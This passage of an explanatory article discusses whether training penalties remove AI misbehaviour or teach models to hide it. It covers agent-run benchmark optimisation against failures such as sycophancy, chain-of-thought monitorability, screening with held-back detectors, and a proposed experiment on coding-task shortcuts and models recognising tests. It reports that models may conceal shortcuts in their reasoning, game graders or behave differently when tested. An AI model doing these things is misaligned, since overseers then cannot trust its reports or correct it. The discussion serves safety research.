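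For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. Their score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of possible improvement they achieved. A method that achieved 90%, 90% and 5% on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 62% but a geometric mean of only 34%. This favours methods that improve every benchmark over those that do very well on only a few. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

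For every failure, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The researchers then ran conversational audits, in which an AI system tried to provoke the failure over one, three or five turns, and the trained models did better in almost every case. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, however, the improvement did not generalise.

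Those separate checks matter because the agents tested roughly 150 methods per failure, and the best of 150 noisy scores is likely to be an overestimate. The same problem affects the comparison with 28 experienced safety researchers. The best agent methods beat the researchers' ideas on all seven failures the researchers worked on, but the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest.

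In another experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored 65% for alignment on the audits, close to the released model's 72%. This is weaker evidence of removal, because the agent had been optimising the audit score. The researchers rejected methods that made the model more aware of being evaluated, to reduce the risk of only teaching it to spot tests.

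Many of the ten failures are hard to hide in an answer. If a model agrees that 7 × 8 is 54 because a user insists on it, the failure is visible in the answer, and the model can only remove it by no longer agreeing, though it could still behave differently outside tests. Failures are easier to hide in written reasoning, because a model can take a shortcut without mentioning it. This difference probably explains much of the contrast with Google's run. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which might reward a failure again.

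### What to leave out of training

One response to the problem is to penalise bad outcomes but not the model's reasoning. Dragan and Popa use the accidental penalty to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. This policy preserves a valuable source of information. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective for finding misbehaviour than looking only at its actions and outputs.

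Training that scores only outcomes can't correct bad reasoning when the outcome looks good. A model that considers deceiving a user and then gives an honest answer gets the full reward. Penalties on outcomes can also hide misbehaviour. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts the researcher John Wentworth's objection that training on human judgements of outputs rewards bad behaviour that looks good and leaves the remaining problems harder to find.

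Leaving the reasoning ungraded doesn't fully protect it either. According to Redwood Research, training on outputs alone can change the reasoning too, and a new model may inherit uninformative reasoning if developers train it on an older model's text. Developers also find it hard to keep the reasoning ungraded. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning.

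The other reply is to train on some measures and keep others for evaluation. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* points out that all alignment training uses proxies, such as a judge's opinion of an answer, so developers must choose which ones to train on. It tentatively favours training on more of them, possibly including some based on the model's reasoning or internal activity, provided developers hold others back.

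A developer can keep a detector out of training and use it only to screen finished models. Suppose 10% of training runs produce a model that hides its misbehaviour, and the detector flags 80% of those models and 5% of the good ones. If the developer discards every flagged model and starts a fresh run, about 2.3% of the models that pass will be hiding misbehaviour. Repeating the process doesn't increase that share, because no model is trained on the detector's output. If the developer used the detector as a penalty instead, training would push every model towards the 20% of cases the detector misses.

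A measure reserved for testing can't directly improve a model, and discarding a large model because of a bad result is expensive. Like any safety test, a reserved measure works only if good models are common to begin with and developers don't tune their training to its results.

The two replies are compatible, since leaving the reasoning ungraded is one way of keeping a measure out of training. It makes sense to train on measures that score the unwanted act itself, such as a wrong answer given to please a user, because there is little to conceal. Measures that rely on a model revealing what it did are better held back for testing. A developer with only one good detector faces a harder choice, because training on it would leave no independent way to check the result.

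### How to tell removal from concealment

Researchers could test whether a penalty removes a behaviour or hides it by choosing a behaviour they can verify independently. For example, they could give a model coding tasks with a known shortcut and run every solution against separate tests that expose it. They would train one copy of the model without a penalty, one with a penalty on outcomes, and one with a penalty on the reasoning. They would then measure how often each copy takes the shortcut and, when it does, how often several detectors that were not used in training catch it.

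If a penalty removes the behaviour, the true rate should fall, and the detectors should still catch about the same share of the remaining cases. If it hides the behaviour, that share should fall while the true rate holds steady. A penalty could also do some of both, which a detector's results alone can't show. To notice a fall in the share caught from 80% to 60%, researchers would need about 80 verified cases from each copy of the model. If the behaviour remained in only 0.4% of attempts, as in the tests of o3, finding 80 cases would take about 20,000 attempts.

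Researchers need a separate check for whether the model recognises that it is being tested. They could vary what the model believes about its graders, as Højmark and colleagues did, and see whether the good behaviour persists when the model believes graders reward something else. Randomly chosen tasks from real use would also help, especially where later evidence shows whether the code worked.
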